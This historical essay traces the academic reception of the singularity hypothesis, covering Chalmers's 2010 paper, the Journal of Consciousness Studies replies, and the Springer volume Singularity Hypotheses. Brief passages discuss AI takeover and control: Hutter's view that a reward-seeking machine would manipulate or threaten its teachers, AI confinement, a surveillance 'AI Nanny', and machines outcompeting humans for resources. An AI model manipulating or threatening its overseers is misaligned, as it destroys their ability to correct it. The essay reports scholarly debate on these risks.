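The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation may not be either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, so he expected one of these methods to lead from AI to AI+ before long.

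Chalmers adapted I. J. Good's reasoning to support the third premise. The first AI+ is better at designing AI than the people who built it, so it can build a better system than they could. That system is a better designer still, and the process continues until it produces AI++. The argument works only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis.

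How far intelligence rises depends on whether the proportional gain holds steady from one generation to the next. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the total gain stays below 22% however many generations there are.

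Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle to do with intelligence itself. He replied that small differences in ability often lead to large differences in what people design. Alan Turing wasn't enormously more intelligent than an average person, yet he helped produce the computer, while the average person designs nothing important. This makes the thesis plausible for a step or two, but it is weak support for a process that has to continue over dozens of generations, each of which may face a harder design problem than the last.

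Chalmers also showed that the argument does not need a general measure of intelligence. It needs one capacity, such as programming skill, that improves the ability to build systems with more of it, and a second capacity that people care about and that tends to grow with the first. Programming skill might grow explosively without much increase in wisdom or happiness, so he treated the link between the two capacities as an open question.

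Chalmers thought a singularity was most likely to be prevented by people, or the machines themselves, not wanting to keep building more intelligent machines. When he raised this at West Point, cadets and staff agreed that the American government would probably not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

Chalmers also came close to the institute's position on how to make the outcome a good one. If a powerful AI valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human existence, he wrote, people couldn't expect to survive in the long run. He considered provably friendly AI an ideal to aim for, but thought it optimistic to expect anyone to reach AI that way first. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral, so if intelligence brings rationality, superintelligent machines might be benign. Chalmers took this possibility seriously, which would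 undercut the institute's case, but he leaned towards David Hume's opposite view, that a system of any intelligence can have any values. The last part of the paper is about uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, and whether the person would survive it.

### Who replied

At a party after the Tucson conference, Chalmers and Uziel Awret agreed that the lecture would suit a special issue of the journal. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012), the plan was to ask philosophers, scientists, futurists and science fiction writers for commentaries and have Chalmers respond. As guest editor, Awret received enough invited and submitted pieces to fill two issues, both published in 2012. He didn't say how many people he had asked.

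The two issues contain 26 commentaries by 28 people. Nine were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers. The others included an economist, a physicist, a neuroscientist and Shulman, the only one Chalmers listed as belonging to the institute. A paper on whole brain emulation that Shulman and Sandberg had submitted to the journal by June 2011 is not among the 26.

In his reply, Chalmers sorted the commentaries by subject and by attitude. The table combines his two lists. "Favourable" covers authors who thought a singularity likely or discussed it sympathetically, and "sceptical" covers mild doubters as well as outright opponents.

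| Main subject | Articles | Favourable | Sceptical | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there will be AI or a singularity | 12 | 4 | 8 | Aleksander, Bringsjord, Greenfield, Heylighen, McCorduck, McDermott, Nunn, Plotnitsky, Prinz, Schmidhuber, Shulman and Bostrom, Tipler |
| How to make it go well | 3 | 2 | 1 | Goertzel, Hanson, Yampolskiy |
| What it would be like | 3 | 3 | 0 | Hutter, Shanahan, Voorhees |
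| Consciousness | 3 | 1 | 1 | Brown (not classed by attitude), Dennett, Kurzweil |
| Personal identity and uploading | 3 | 3 | 0 | Blackmore, Corabi and Schneider, Dainton |
| Science fiction and theology | 2 | 2 | 0 | Broderick, Steinhart |

Fifteen of the 26 were therefore mainly about the argument or the risk, a respectable share for a journal of consciousness studies, and six were about consciousness or personal identity. But only three authors wrote mainly about how to get a good outcome, one of them Goertzel, the institute's former director of research. He proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would delay further progress until people understood the risks. Chalmers worried that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so someone would have a better AI by the time it was ready. Yampolskiy's article was about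 confining an AI.

Two of the sceptics thought the subject was a distraction. McDermott was more worried about environmental catastrophe leading to nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett was more worried about people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, and that thousands could think about the internet and millions about the environment.

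The quality of the engagement disappointed Chalmers more. Four of the seven outright sceptics hardly addressed his arguments, and nobody focused on the proportionality thesis, though he thought the whole case might depend on it. The philosopher David Thorstad attacked the case's assumptions about growth much later, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

The best challenge Chalmers had heard to the thesis came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, who pointed out that Good's argument works just as well for teaching. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, would also be better at teaching teachers, whose pupils would be better still, producing a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because human brains have limits. Chalmers said that designing AI might differ from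 teaching in these respects. Still, the parody shows that Good's reasoning proves nothing without a reason to think that design ability compounds in a way that teaching ability doesn't.

In its summer 2011 appeal, the institute had cited the coming special issue as evidence of "broad discussion in academia". The discussion was broad, but Awret had solicited many of the pieces, so they are better evidence of what academics would write when asked to respond to a famous colleague than of how many cared about the subject.

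### Hutter on speed and intelligence

Hutter agreed with essentially everything in Chalmers's paper but doubted that anyone would see intelligence explode. He imagined a society of minds running on computers in a simulated world. If the minds and their surroundings speed up together, nobody inside notices, except that the real world, if they can see it, seems to slow down. People outside can record events and replay them slowly for a while, but they fall further behind. Eventually they may see only noise, because nobody can tell perfectly compressed information from random data.

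Outsiders could safely watch such a society as long as it kept rebuilding the same matter into better computers. If it kept turning more matter into computers, they would have to compete with it for resources, and Hutter expected them to lose. He also thought that an ideally intelligent machine that cared only about reward would probably manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more of it. Hutter, who had a university post, shared these worries with the institute.

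He also doubted whether intelligence has room to explode. Noughts and crosses has perfect strategies that no amount of intelligence can improve on. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it takes so much computing that programs can only get closer to it. Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed a general measure of intelligence that also has an upper limit, scoring an agent between 0 and 1 for how well it achieves its goals across all possible environments. The highest score belongs to an ideal agent called AIXI, which no computer can run.

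Whether intelligence appears to explode can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose that perfect chess counts as 1 and that successive programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. If *I* is a program's score, the scale 1/(1 − *I*) gives the same three programs 10, 100 and 1,000, which seem to be heading to infinity, although the programs play exactly as before. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible, since a program that gains a thousandth of a point has become only a tiny bit more intelligent. Chalmers had noted in 2010 that for almost any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is a rescaled one on which it doesn't. His comparison with the mouse avoided this problem because it required only a gap that people would recognise as enormous.

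The question, then, is how far humans are below the maximum level of intelligence. Hutter doubted that they were near it but couldn't rule it out. Chalmers thought it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the limit. Even if it had, he argued, greater speed could take a machine most of the way to superintelligence. A machine that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. He also thought that people inside an explosion would probably find something unaccelerated to compare themselves with. People outside, he thought, would notice side effects, perhaps including their own sudden death, and it would then hardly matter to them whether "intelligence explosion" was the right name.

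### Hanson on trends and generations

In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), Robin Hanson accepted Chalmers's conclusion but dismissed most of his reasoning. Hanson agreed that civilisation would have vastly greater mental capacities within centuries, and he expected conflicts between more and less capable creatures. But he thought the growth followed from simple extrapolation of historical trends, and that the conflicts were the same kind that generations have always had with one another.

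Chalmers tested the extrapolation on IQ scores, which had been rising by about three points a decade. At that rate they would rise 90 points in 300 years. This would produce people well beyond the present range, but the gap would be far smaller than the one between a human and a mouse. In his commentary, Hutter described a stronger trend, Hanson's on economic growth. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming and every 900 years after it, and has doubled about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Another such jump could reduce the doubling time to a month or a week. Hanson thought the most likely cause would be the arrival of superhuman machine intelligence, so anyone who relies on the trend still needs a reason to expect such machines. Chalmers tried to give one with his premises.

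On conflict, Hanson observed that children start out at the mercy of their elders, who later grow weak and depend on the young. Societies handle this with laws and contracts, so he suggested that older generations pay younger ones, including machines, to keep certain loyalties. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer far more powerful machines, or that the machines would have much reason to respect human law. He pointed to what happened to indigenous societies when invaders arrived. He conceded that contracts might work if the machines' values were similar enough to human values. Someone would first have to get those values right, which was the problem the institute had started with.

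### McDermott's complexity objection

McDermott's *Response to The Singularity by David Chalmers* (2012) focuses on the step to superintelligence. He objected that a series of improvements, each much smaller than the last, will approach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had excluded this case by defining each new system as better than its creator by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but the disagreement then becomes whether such systems can always be built, which again depends on the proportionality thesis. McDermott also argued that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that he had used extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, for which a small extension is enough.

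McDermott didn't have space in the journal for a more technical argument, so he put it in a separate note, *Theorem (informal statement)*. In it, McDermott (2012) maintained that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows fairly slowly with their size. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but the question was still open in early December 2026.

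To prove the theorem, McDermott counted a method as extendible only if each improved program could quickly solve every problem in one of the hardest classes in NP, up to a size that grew at each step. Muehlhauser and Salamon answered in their chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses* that an intelligence explosion requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people, who can't solve all those problems quickly either. For example, no known method quickly finds the shortest route through every set of towns, but a program can still plan deliveries far better than any human dispatcher.

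Muehlhauser sent McDermott the passage and reported that McDermott agreed with it. The exchange was a small success for academic publishing, since a specialist made an objection precise enough to answer and then accepted the answer. It did not address McDermott's other doubts, including his view that hardware breakthroughs come unpredictably.

Selmer Bringsjord's objection had a similar weakness. He argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create a machine of a more powerful mathematical class, and so can't reach AI++. Chalmers replied that if human minds are ordinary computers in this sense, then mice and Einstein belong to the same class, so intelligence can vary greatly within it.

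### What evolution implies about the difficulty of AI

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, the symposium's one paper from the institute, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) found a gap in Chalmers's evolutionary argument. They pointed out that intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, even if this happens on only one planet in a billion. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

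To see how the effect changes the argument, suppose that 1,000 planets have life. If intelligence is easy to evolve, it appears on 100 of them, and if it is hard, it appears on one. You start out thinking that easy and hard are equally likely, then take into account that intelligence evolved on your planet.

- If you treat Earth as a planet picked at random, the chance of finding intelligence here is 100 in 1,000 if it is easy and 1 in 1,000 if it is hard. The evidence favours "easy" by 100 to 1, and you become 99% confident of it.
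- If you treat yourself as an intelligent observer picked at random, you were certain to find yourself on a planet where intelligence evolved. The evidence favours neither side, and you stay at 50%. Philosophers call this rule the Self-Sampling Assumption.
- If you also count your own existence as evidence for theories on which more observers exist, "easy" gains by 100 to 1 because it produces 100 times as many civilisations. You are back at 99%. This extra rule is the Self-Indication Assumption.

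The evolutionary argument therefore still holds for anyone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption, but many philosophers would rather give up that rule than accept so much certainty from so little evidence. Shulman and Bostrom considered the hypothesis that intelligence is so hard that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Even if all the ordinary evidence favoured this hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who followed the rule should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false.

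People who use only the Self-Sampling Assumption need evidence that the selection effect can't distort, such as intelligence that evolved outside the human line, because observers would exist with or without it. Octopuses developed memory and tool use, though their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants developed these abilities too. This suggests that getting from a primitive nervous system to a clever animal wasn't extremely difficult. But nervous systems may have evolved only once, and the common ancestor may have had some other lucky feature that all its clever descendants inherited.

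The timing of human evolution provides further evidence. A step is "hard" if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t* to the power *n*, so if there are many steps, nearly all the planets that complete them will do so close to the end of their habitable period. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce people and would probably have stayed habitable for another 1.1 billion. With seven hard steps, a little over a fifth of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did, compared with only about one in three billion if there were 100. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps, and at most one since the human line split from that of chimpanzees.

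Shulman and Bostrom were much less hopeful about producing AI by rerunning evolution on a computer. They estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The most powerful supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. Multiplying their figures for the number of neurons and the computation required puts the lower end nearer 10³⁴. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by selecting only for intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether it would fall by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

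Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. Chalmers called their discussion thorough and had little to add. He was fairly sympathetic to the Self-Indication Assumption and agreed with their point about octopuses. But because of their paper, and a separate worry about complexity raised by Arkady Plotnitsky, he decided to rely mainly on the emulation argument and give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

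Chalmers changed his own case in response to this research, which is good evidence that the institute could produce work that a leading academic took seriously. The episode also counts against the suspicion that the institute's papers were only advocacy, because Shulman had helped to weaken an argument for a conclusion that the institute wanted people to accept. But Chalmers was hardly a new convert, as he and Shulman had been in contact since at least 2010 and had commented on each other's drafts.

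### Tipler's paper

In his article for the symposium, the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable. In his view the universe must eventually collapse, because if it expanded forever its black holes would evaporate, which he thought would violate quantum mechanics. He concluded that artificial intelligence must exist, because only intelligent beings could make the collapse follow the particular course it has to take, and no carbon-based life could survive the heat. He also argued that the singularity would inevitably be good.

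Chalmers said he lacked the expertise to assess the physics but expected most physicists to question several of its main claims. He also pointed out that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the physics is right, because machines no more intelligent than people might be able to steer the collapse.

LessWrong readers were less polite. In *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*, one complained that Tipler insisted on a closed universe against the consensus of cosmologists and had derived a system of ethics from a quotation by the physicist Richard Feynman. The reader asked, "This was a peer-reviewed journal, right?" Another wondered whether the institute should try to publish in philosophy journals at all, since the aim was presumably to gain status by association with respected thinkers, and this "isn't really the kind of thinking anyone would want to be associated with".

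A defender of peer review replied that if such a paper could pass, people would think even less of work that had never been submitted for review or had failed it. This assumes that referees had read the paper closely. Another commenter explained that editors often solicit the articles in a special issue and ask for few changes, but didn't know whether that had happened here. The journal showed signs of loose editing elsewhere in the issue. It printed a faulty draft of McDermott's response, so the LessWrong post linked to a corrected version.

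The damage was probably small. Nobody in the thread knew of an academic or donor who thought less of the institute because of Tipler, and Shulman and Bostrom's paper came out in the other issue. But these readers wanted the institute to succeed, and the journal had given them a reason to doubt the plan. One who looked through its back issues was "far from impressed", then found a ranking that put it above *Noûs* and *Ethics*, two of the best-regarded journals in philosophy, and wondered whether the ranking was broken.

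## The Springer volume Singularity Hypotheses

Springer's *Singularity Hypotheses* was the other large academic collection of the period. Unlike the symposium in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which was about one famous philosopher's paper, it was not organised around a single work. Amnon Eden, who had run the singularity track at the Munich conference, edited it with three other academics. The institute's people took part only as contributors, so the book shows how academics treated the institute's subject when people outside the institute chose the questions.

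### Conference tracks and a cancelled journal issue

Eden organised his first track on the subject for the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Barcelona in July 2009. *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies*, the call for papers, listed eight topics. Half of them were about accelerating progress, including the "Law of Accelerating Returns", Ray Kurzweil's name for an exponential trend in technology. Eden also offered to consider the papers for a special issue of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. His 2010 call for the Munich track, which had the same title, added "safe and unsafe artificial general intelligence", a topic much closer to the institute's concerns. Shulman and others from the institute had spoken at the 2009 conference, which may explain the change.

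The institute also hoped to publish in *Minds and Machines*. In late 2009 the journal was inviting articles of 4,000 to 12,000 words for a special issue on transhumanism, cognitive enhancement and AI, with a deadline in January 2010. Some of the institute's supporters began drafting one together on a wiki page, and staff were planning their own paper on machine ethics. The special issue fell through, leaving two of the institute's papers without a venue. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College who had edited the journal, became one of Eden's co-editors at Springer, but nothing suggests that they intended the book to replace the special issue.

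By November 2010 the editors had started a blog for the book. In one post, Singularity Hypotheses' *Motivation David Chalmers* (2010), they quoted Chalmers's complaint that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had shown little interest in the singularity, and hoped the book would help change this. They cited the quotation as "this volume/forthcoming", so they apparently expected a chapter from him, but the finished book doesn't have one.

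The editors Eden, Søraker, Moor and Eric Steinhart issued the call for essays in *The Singularity Hypothesis*. Authors had to send an abstract by 15 January 2011 and an essay of about 7,000 words by 30 September. The editors tentatively planned to announce their decisions on "30 February 2012". Johnny Søraker taught philosophy at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, and Steinhart at William Paterson University in New Jersey. None of the four editors worked for the institute or for FHI.

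The call promised peer review but didn't specify who would do it. In *About the Volume*, the editors wrote that they had invited prominent thinkers from several disciplines to contribute, so they evidently used both an open call and invitations. Muehlhauser's experience suggests that referees read at least some of the chapters closely enough to improve them. Springer released the electronic edition on 3 April 2013 and the hardback ten days later, but the copyright date is 2012, so some people cite the book under that year.

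Eden, Moor and colleagues gave the contributors to *Singularity Hypotheses* 15 questions, aiming to turn the singularity into "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture". Several questions were about what was accelerating and how to measure it, and one was about the necessary and sufficient conditions for an intelligence explosion. The editors also asked about the consequences for society, but not about how to make a superintelligent machine safe. They mainly wanted to know whether a singularity was a credible idea, while the institute wanted to discuss what to do about one.

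### Who wrote the book

Steinhart's online table of contents, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, lists 20 chapters and 21 commentaries.

| Authors | Chapters | Commentaries |
|---|---|---|
| The editors, with the transhumanist writer David Pearce | 1 (the overview) | 0 |
| Institute staff and associates | 4 (Muehlhauser and Salamon; Muehlhauser and Helm; Yampolskiy and Fox; Yudkowsky) | 2 (Yudkowsky; Michael Anissimov) |
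| FHI | 0 | 0 |
| Other writers who thought machine superintelligence likely, or worth planning for | 5 (Arel; Schmidhuber; Loosemore and Goertzel; Miller; Omohundro) | 5 (Vinge, three; Kurzweil; Arel) |
| Writers on human enhancement, brain emulation and posthumans | 4 (Pearce; Koene; Bray; Roden) | 1 (Koene) |
| Authors in the sceptical part | 6 (Horvitz and Selman; Modis; Plebe and Perconti; Proudfoot; the Bringsjords and Bello; Chaisson) | 2 (Modis; the Bringsjords and Bello) |
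| Other commentators, mostly academics | 0 | 11 |

The institute had planned three chapters and ended up with four, although the book does not include Dewey's proposed chapter on containing superintelligence or Shulman and Armstrong's on collective action. Without Armstrong's chapter, FHI had none, which is surprising for the group with the strongest academic record on the subject.

The institute's authors wrote four of the book's 20 chapters, including three of the five in the part on their subject, "Concerns About Artificial Superintelligence". The other two chapters in that part were by Steve Omohundro and the economist James Miller, both former speakers at the institute's Summit. Academics with no connection to the institute mostly wrote about other questions, so the book is weak evidence that they had taken up the institute's problem by 2012.

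The commentaries are slightly better evidence. Colin Allen, one of the machine ethicists the institute had wanted to reach, commented on Yudkowsky's chapter, and he and Wendell Wallach commented on Omohundro's. A commentary was usually only two or three pages long and took much less work than a chapter, but a specialist had to read the argument and publish an opinion of it.

Seventeen chapters have at least one commentary, and their authors had no space in the book to reply. This usually gave proponents the last word in the sceptical part, where they wrote seven of the nine commentaries.

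### The AAAI panel

The sceptical part opens with a reprint of an interim report that predates the book project. The report is by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the AAAI, the main American society of AI researchers. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

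The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. It recommended telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why AI scientists were not worried about them. The members agreed, however, that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", even though the panel had already judged one unlikely.

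Two other subgroups examined nearer-term problems. One considered malware that could learn about its victims over a long period, and recommended work on machines that could explain their reasoning and uncertainties to people. The other discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake, and how people are affected by interacting with machines that only appear to care about them.

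Itamar Arel, a computer scientist, replied that AI researchers had been disappointed so often that they now thought only about narrow systems. He expected a breakthrough to come from neuroscience, perhaps soon, and warned that dismissing the more extreme scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of the singularity, mostly picked out points he agreed with. Neither argued in detail that the panel was wrong about the odds.

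The report shows that prominent AI researchers were discussing an intelligence explosion before the institute's publishing effort began. Some panellists thought that non-experts saw the matter as urgent, and the chairs mentioned Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of it. Popular writing had at least helped bring the subject to the panel's attention.

### Modis and Kurzweil on the shape of growth

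Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, argued that the singularity cannot happen because nothing in nature keeps growing exponentially. A population of rabbits in a fenced field grows faster and faster at first, then slows down as it approaches the number the field can support. Its growth follows an S-curve, for which Modis gave the standard formula:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

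Here *M* is the final limit, *t₀* is the time when growth is halfway to that limit, and *a* determines how steep the curve is. Long before *t₀*, the S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. If the limit is 100, the matching exponential is at about 15 when the S-curve reaches 13, and at 100 when the S-curve reaches 50. Modis thought most people would accept that the curves had separated by the first of these points, when the limit is only seven or eight times the current level. He equated this point with the "knee" where Kurzweil saw progress suddenly taking off, and concluded that about one order of magnitude of growth remained.

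The arithmetic is right, but it gives the limit only for a curve that has visibly begun to bend. If a trend still looks exponential, its limit could be ten times the present level or ten billion times. Modis therefore had to show that the bending had started. He cited the growth of American GDP, the number of internet users and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He also calculated that, if the exponential pattern of historical milestones had continued, 2025 alone would bring more of them than the whole 20th century, and he wrote that many were already overdue by that standard.

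Kurzweil replied, in the longest commentary in the book, that Modis had measured the wrong things. The number of internet users has a limit, and so does any one way of making computers. But engineers had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and the number of calculations a dollar could buy had risen exponentially throughout. Kurzweil added that software improves too. One production planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, an improvement of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

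Modis had anticipated part of this. He argued that a series of S-curves fits inside a larger S-curve, which also eventually levels off. Kurzweil called this irrelevant, but he accepted that physics sets a limit and put it trillions of times above current performance. They agreed that growth would stop but disagreed enormously about when. Muehlhauser and Salamon had stated in their chapter that they assumed neither exponential trends nor the continuation of Moore's law, so Modis could be right about both without refuting the institute's argument.

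### Plebe and Perconti's slowdown, and Yudkowsky's answer

Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, cognitive scientists at the University of Messina, accepted that people might one day build intelligent machines. They doubted that progress toward that goal would speed up, because every advance seemed to reveal more work. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered how cells in the cortex's first visual area respond to what an animal sees. Researchers hoped artificial vision would soon follow, then learned that this area does only a small and simple part of visual processing. The study of vision split into separate work on colour, motion, depth, faces and much else.

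Plebe and Perconti modeled this pattern mathematically. They defined the distance to full intelligence as the sum of the gaps between machine performance and a fully intelligent standard on every ability that researchers had identified. Each gap shrinks as research continues, but after some years many of the abilities give rise to new ones, on which machines start from nothing.

A simpler version shows how the total gap can rise while each individual gap shrinks. It starts with one ability, which has a gap of 1. Every decade, each existing gap halves, and each known ability leads researchers to one more, which starts with a gap of 1.

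- After one decade there are two abilities, with gaps of 0.5 and 1, so the distance is 1.5.
- After two decades there are four, with gaps of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1, so the distance is 2.75.

In a milder version of their model, Plebe and Perconti assumed that later discoveries matter less and become rarer. The distance then stayed near its starting level for the hundred years they simulated.

The model captures a common experience in research, but the distance can grow simply because people have added to their list of what intelligence involves, even if the machines have not got worse and the goal has not moved. Plebe and Perconti acknowledged that their measure was not absolute. If the complete list is finite, researchers will eventually stop adding to it, and from then on the distance can only fall.

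In his commentary, Yudkowsky took their hypothesis to mean that greater effort yields diminishing returns in intelligence, and he argued that evolution shows the opposite. Natural selection took far longer to get from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, than from *Australopithecus* to us, so roughly constant pressure had produced increasing results. He compared an AI that improves itself to a nuclear pile in which each neutron produces 1.0006 new ones on average. That small surplus multiplies the number of neutrons by about 400 after 10,000 generations, unless something absorbs them.

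This only partly answers their argument. Plebe and Perconti were describing how human researchers keep finding new components of the mind, and the speed of human evolution has little bearing on that. But Yudkowsky did find the model's weakest assumption, that research continues at the same pace even after machines become good enough to do it. Plebe and Perconti had considered machines that design machines in a separate section, where they objected that no artificial system had yet designed a new algorithm. That was reasonable in 2012, but AI systems have since designed new algorithms. Plebe and Perconti had no space for a reply, so they couldn't explain whether faster research would also speed up the discovery of new problems.

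### The charge of religion

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared predictions of the singularity with the promises of traditional religions. She wrote mainly about Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Frank Tipler, who expected people to live on as software, and about Tipler's idea that future machines would bring back the dead as simulations. Both ideas depend on the theory that a person is a pattern of information, which can continue in a different body or a computer.

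Proudfoot's main objection was that patterns, apparently unlike people, can be copied. If you are your pattern, and a computer runs two copies of it, B and C, then both are you. B and C must therefore be the same person, although they are in different places and may soon lead different lives. She considered the reply that statements of identity can be partly true, so that each copy is you only to some degree, but she doubted that this would satisfy anyone who wanted to survive death. She also pointed out that Kurzweil kept the theory despite admitting that a copy made during his lifetime wouldn't be him.

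The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen agreed with most of Proudfoot's conclusions but called her treatment of identity "analytic nitpicking". He wrote that in ordinary life he was the same person as 40 years earlier because his body and personality had changed gradually, without a break. A simulation created long after his death would lack that continuity, as well as his body and surroundings. This was probably the most productive of the exchanges, because Heylighen found a different reason for Proudfoot's conclusion and explained why he preferred it, but it had little to do with the danger of AI. When Proudfoot discussed the motives of future machines, she warned against assuming that they would feel grateful to the humans who made them possible, and the institute would have agreed.

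Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made the religious comparison more formally. They considered belief in momentous, unseen events far from the present, such as the miracles of Christianity. A person might support such a belief by reasoning from accepted principles or by citing observations. They found that the main argument for the singularity succeeded in neither way, and concluded that people who believed in it were fideists, people who rely on faith. They didn't claim that the singularity would never happen, so their criticism is strongest against people who are sure it will, and weaker against authors such as Muehlhauser and Salamon, who argued only that there was a substantial chance.

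The last of the sceptics, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, largely accepted the idea of acceleration. He measured complexity by the energy that flows through a given mass in a given time, and argued that this had been rising since the Big Bang, through stars and living things to human technology. He objected only to treating the next step as special, because he thought it would matter no more than many earlier ones. That may be true for the universe as a whole, but the step could still matter a great deal to humans.

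### Reviews and endorsements

Nazaretyan (2014) reviewed *Singularity Hypotheses* in four pages of *Minds and Machines*, which Moor had once edited. He cited only Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and his own book on global forecasting. He introduced the volume to the philosophers of AI whom Muehlhauser had wanted to reach, but he compared it with Kurzweil's version of the singularity.

*Review by Hal Linstone* (2013) is a draft review for *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, where Linstone was editor in chief. He found the book very thought-provoking and the sceptical part "the most provocative". His only complaint was that the book neglected some of the most incisive writing on the subject, such as a paper by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas on how many singularities are near. He also called Modis's chapter excellent, but Modis sat on the journal's editorial board, so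 this praise wasn't entirely independent.

Bayesian Investor's blog review *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013) was less enthusiastic. The reviewer thought the papers were "of widely varying quality" and liked some of the discussion of what ethics to build into an AGI. He thought several chapters were like cautious versions of LessWrong. Those chapters would have offered little new to the forum's readers, but much of their purpose had been to put the same ideas into a form that academics would accept.

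The warmest comments are endorsements, which the editors collected on their blog under the heading of reviews. Springer's page for *Singularity Hypotheses* reproduces eight of them. Hutter, who had already written about the singularity for the symposium on Chalmers, was pleased that it had "finally" become a socially, philosophically and scientifically acceptable topic. The editors reposted a five-star Amazon review by the sociologist Ted Goertzel, the father of contributor Ben Goertzel. He complained that many of the sceptics "demolish straw men" by showing that nobody could prove the singularity would happen.

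Springer also shortened the endorsement by David Wood, the chair of a futurist group in London. On Springer's page, Wood calls the book a sign of the coming birth of a new field and congratulates the editors. In the full version on the editors' blog, Singularity Hypotheses, he also says there was still "too much dissent over fundamentals" and that the contributors often seemed to be "speaking right past each other". That criticism fits Yudkowsky's reply to Plebe and Perconti better than Heylighen's reply to Proudfoot.

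In 2016 the Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd gave a more detached recommendation. He found the arguments on both sides less interesting than the fact that "many serious people" now cared about the topic. Winograd was the kind of established academic the institute had hoped to impress, and the book persuaded him that the subject had a serious following.

### The second volume

The editors thought well enough of the first book to plan another within weeks. Eden, Callaghan and Miller (2013), in *Call for Contributions, The Technological Singularity*, asked for essays on the consequences of the singularity and plausible ways of reaching it, particularly from economics, business, history and the social sciences. James Miller had written a chapter for the first volume, and Vic Callaghan was a colleague of Eden's at Essex. This time the editors specified that at least one editor and one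 specialist would review each submission.

The editors set a deadline of 15 June 2013 for abstracts and hoped to publish at the end of 2014, but the book didn't come out until 2017. It had 14 chapters, and risks and responses to them now came first. Eden was no longer an editor. Callaghan and Miller now edited the book with Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Roman Yampolskiy, who had co-written one of the institute's four chapters in the first volume.

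## What the institute's review papers argued

Two of the institute's four chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses* reviewed existing work. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote about whether an intelligence explosion was likely, and Muehlhauser and Louie Helm wrote about why it would be hard to give a very powerful machine good goals. In 2013 the institute published two long reports on its own website. An academic who didn't want to read LessWrong could have found most of the institute's case in these four works.

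### Three claims and a definition

In "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", their chapter in the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that there was a substantial chance people would create human-level AI before 2100. They also argued that human-level AI, if created, had a good chance of leading to vastly superhuman AI through an intelligence explosion. In their view, an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit people enormously.

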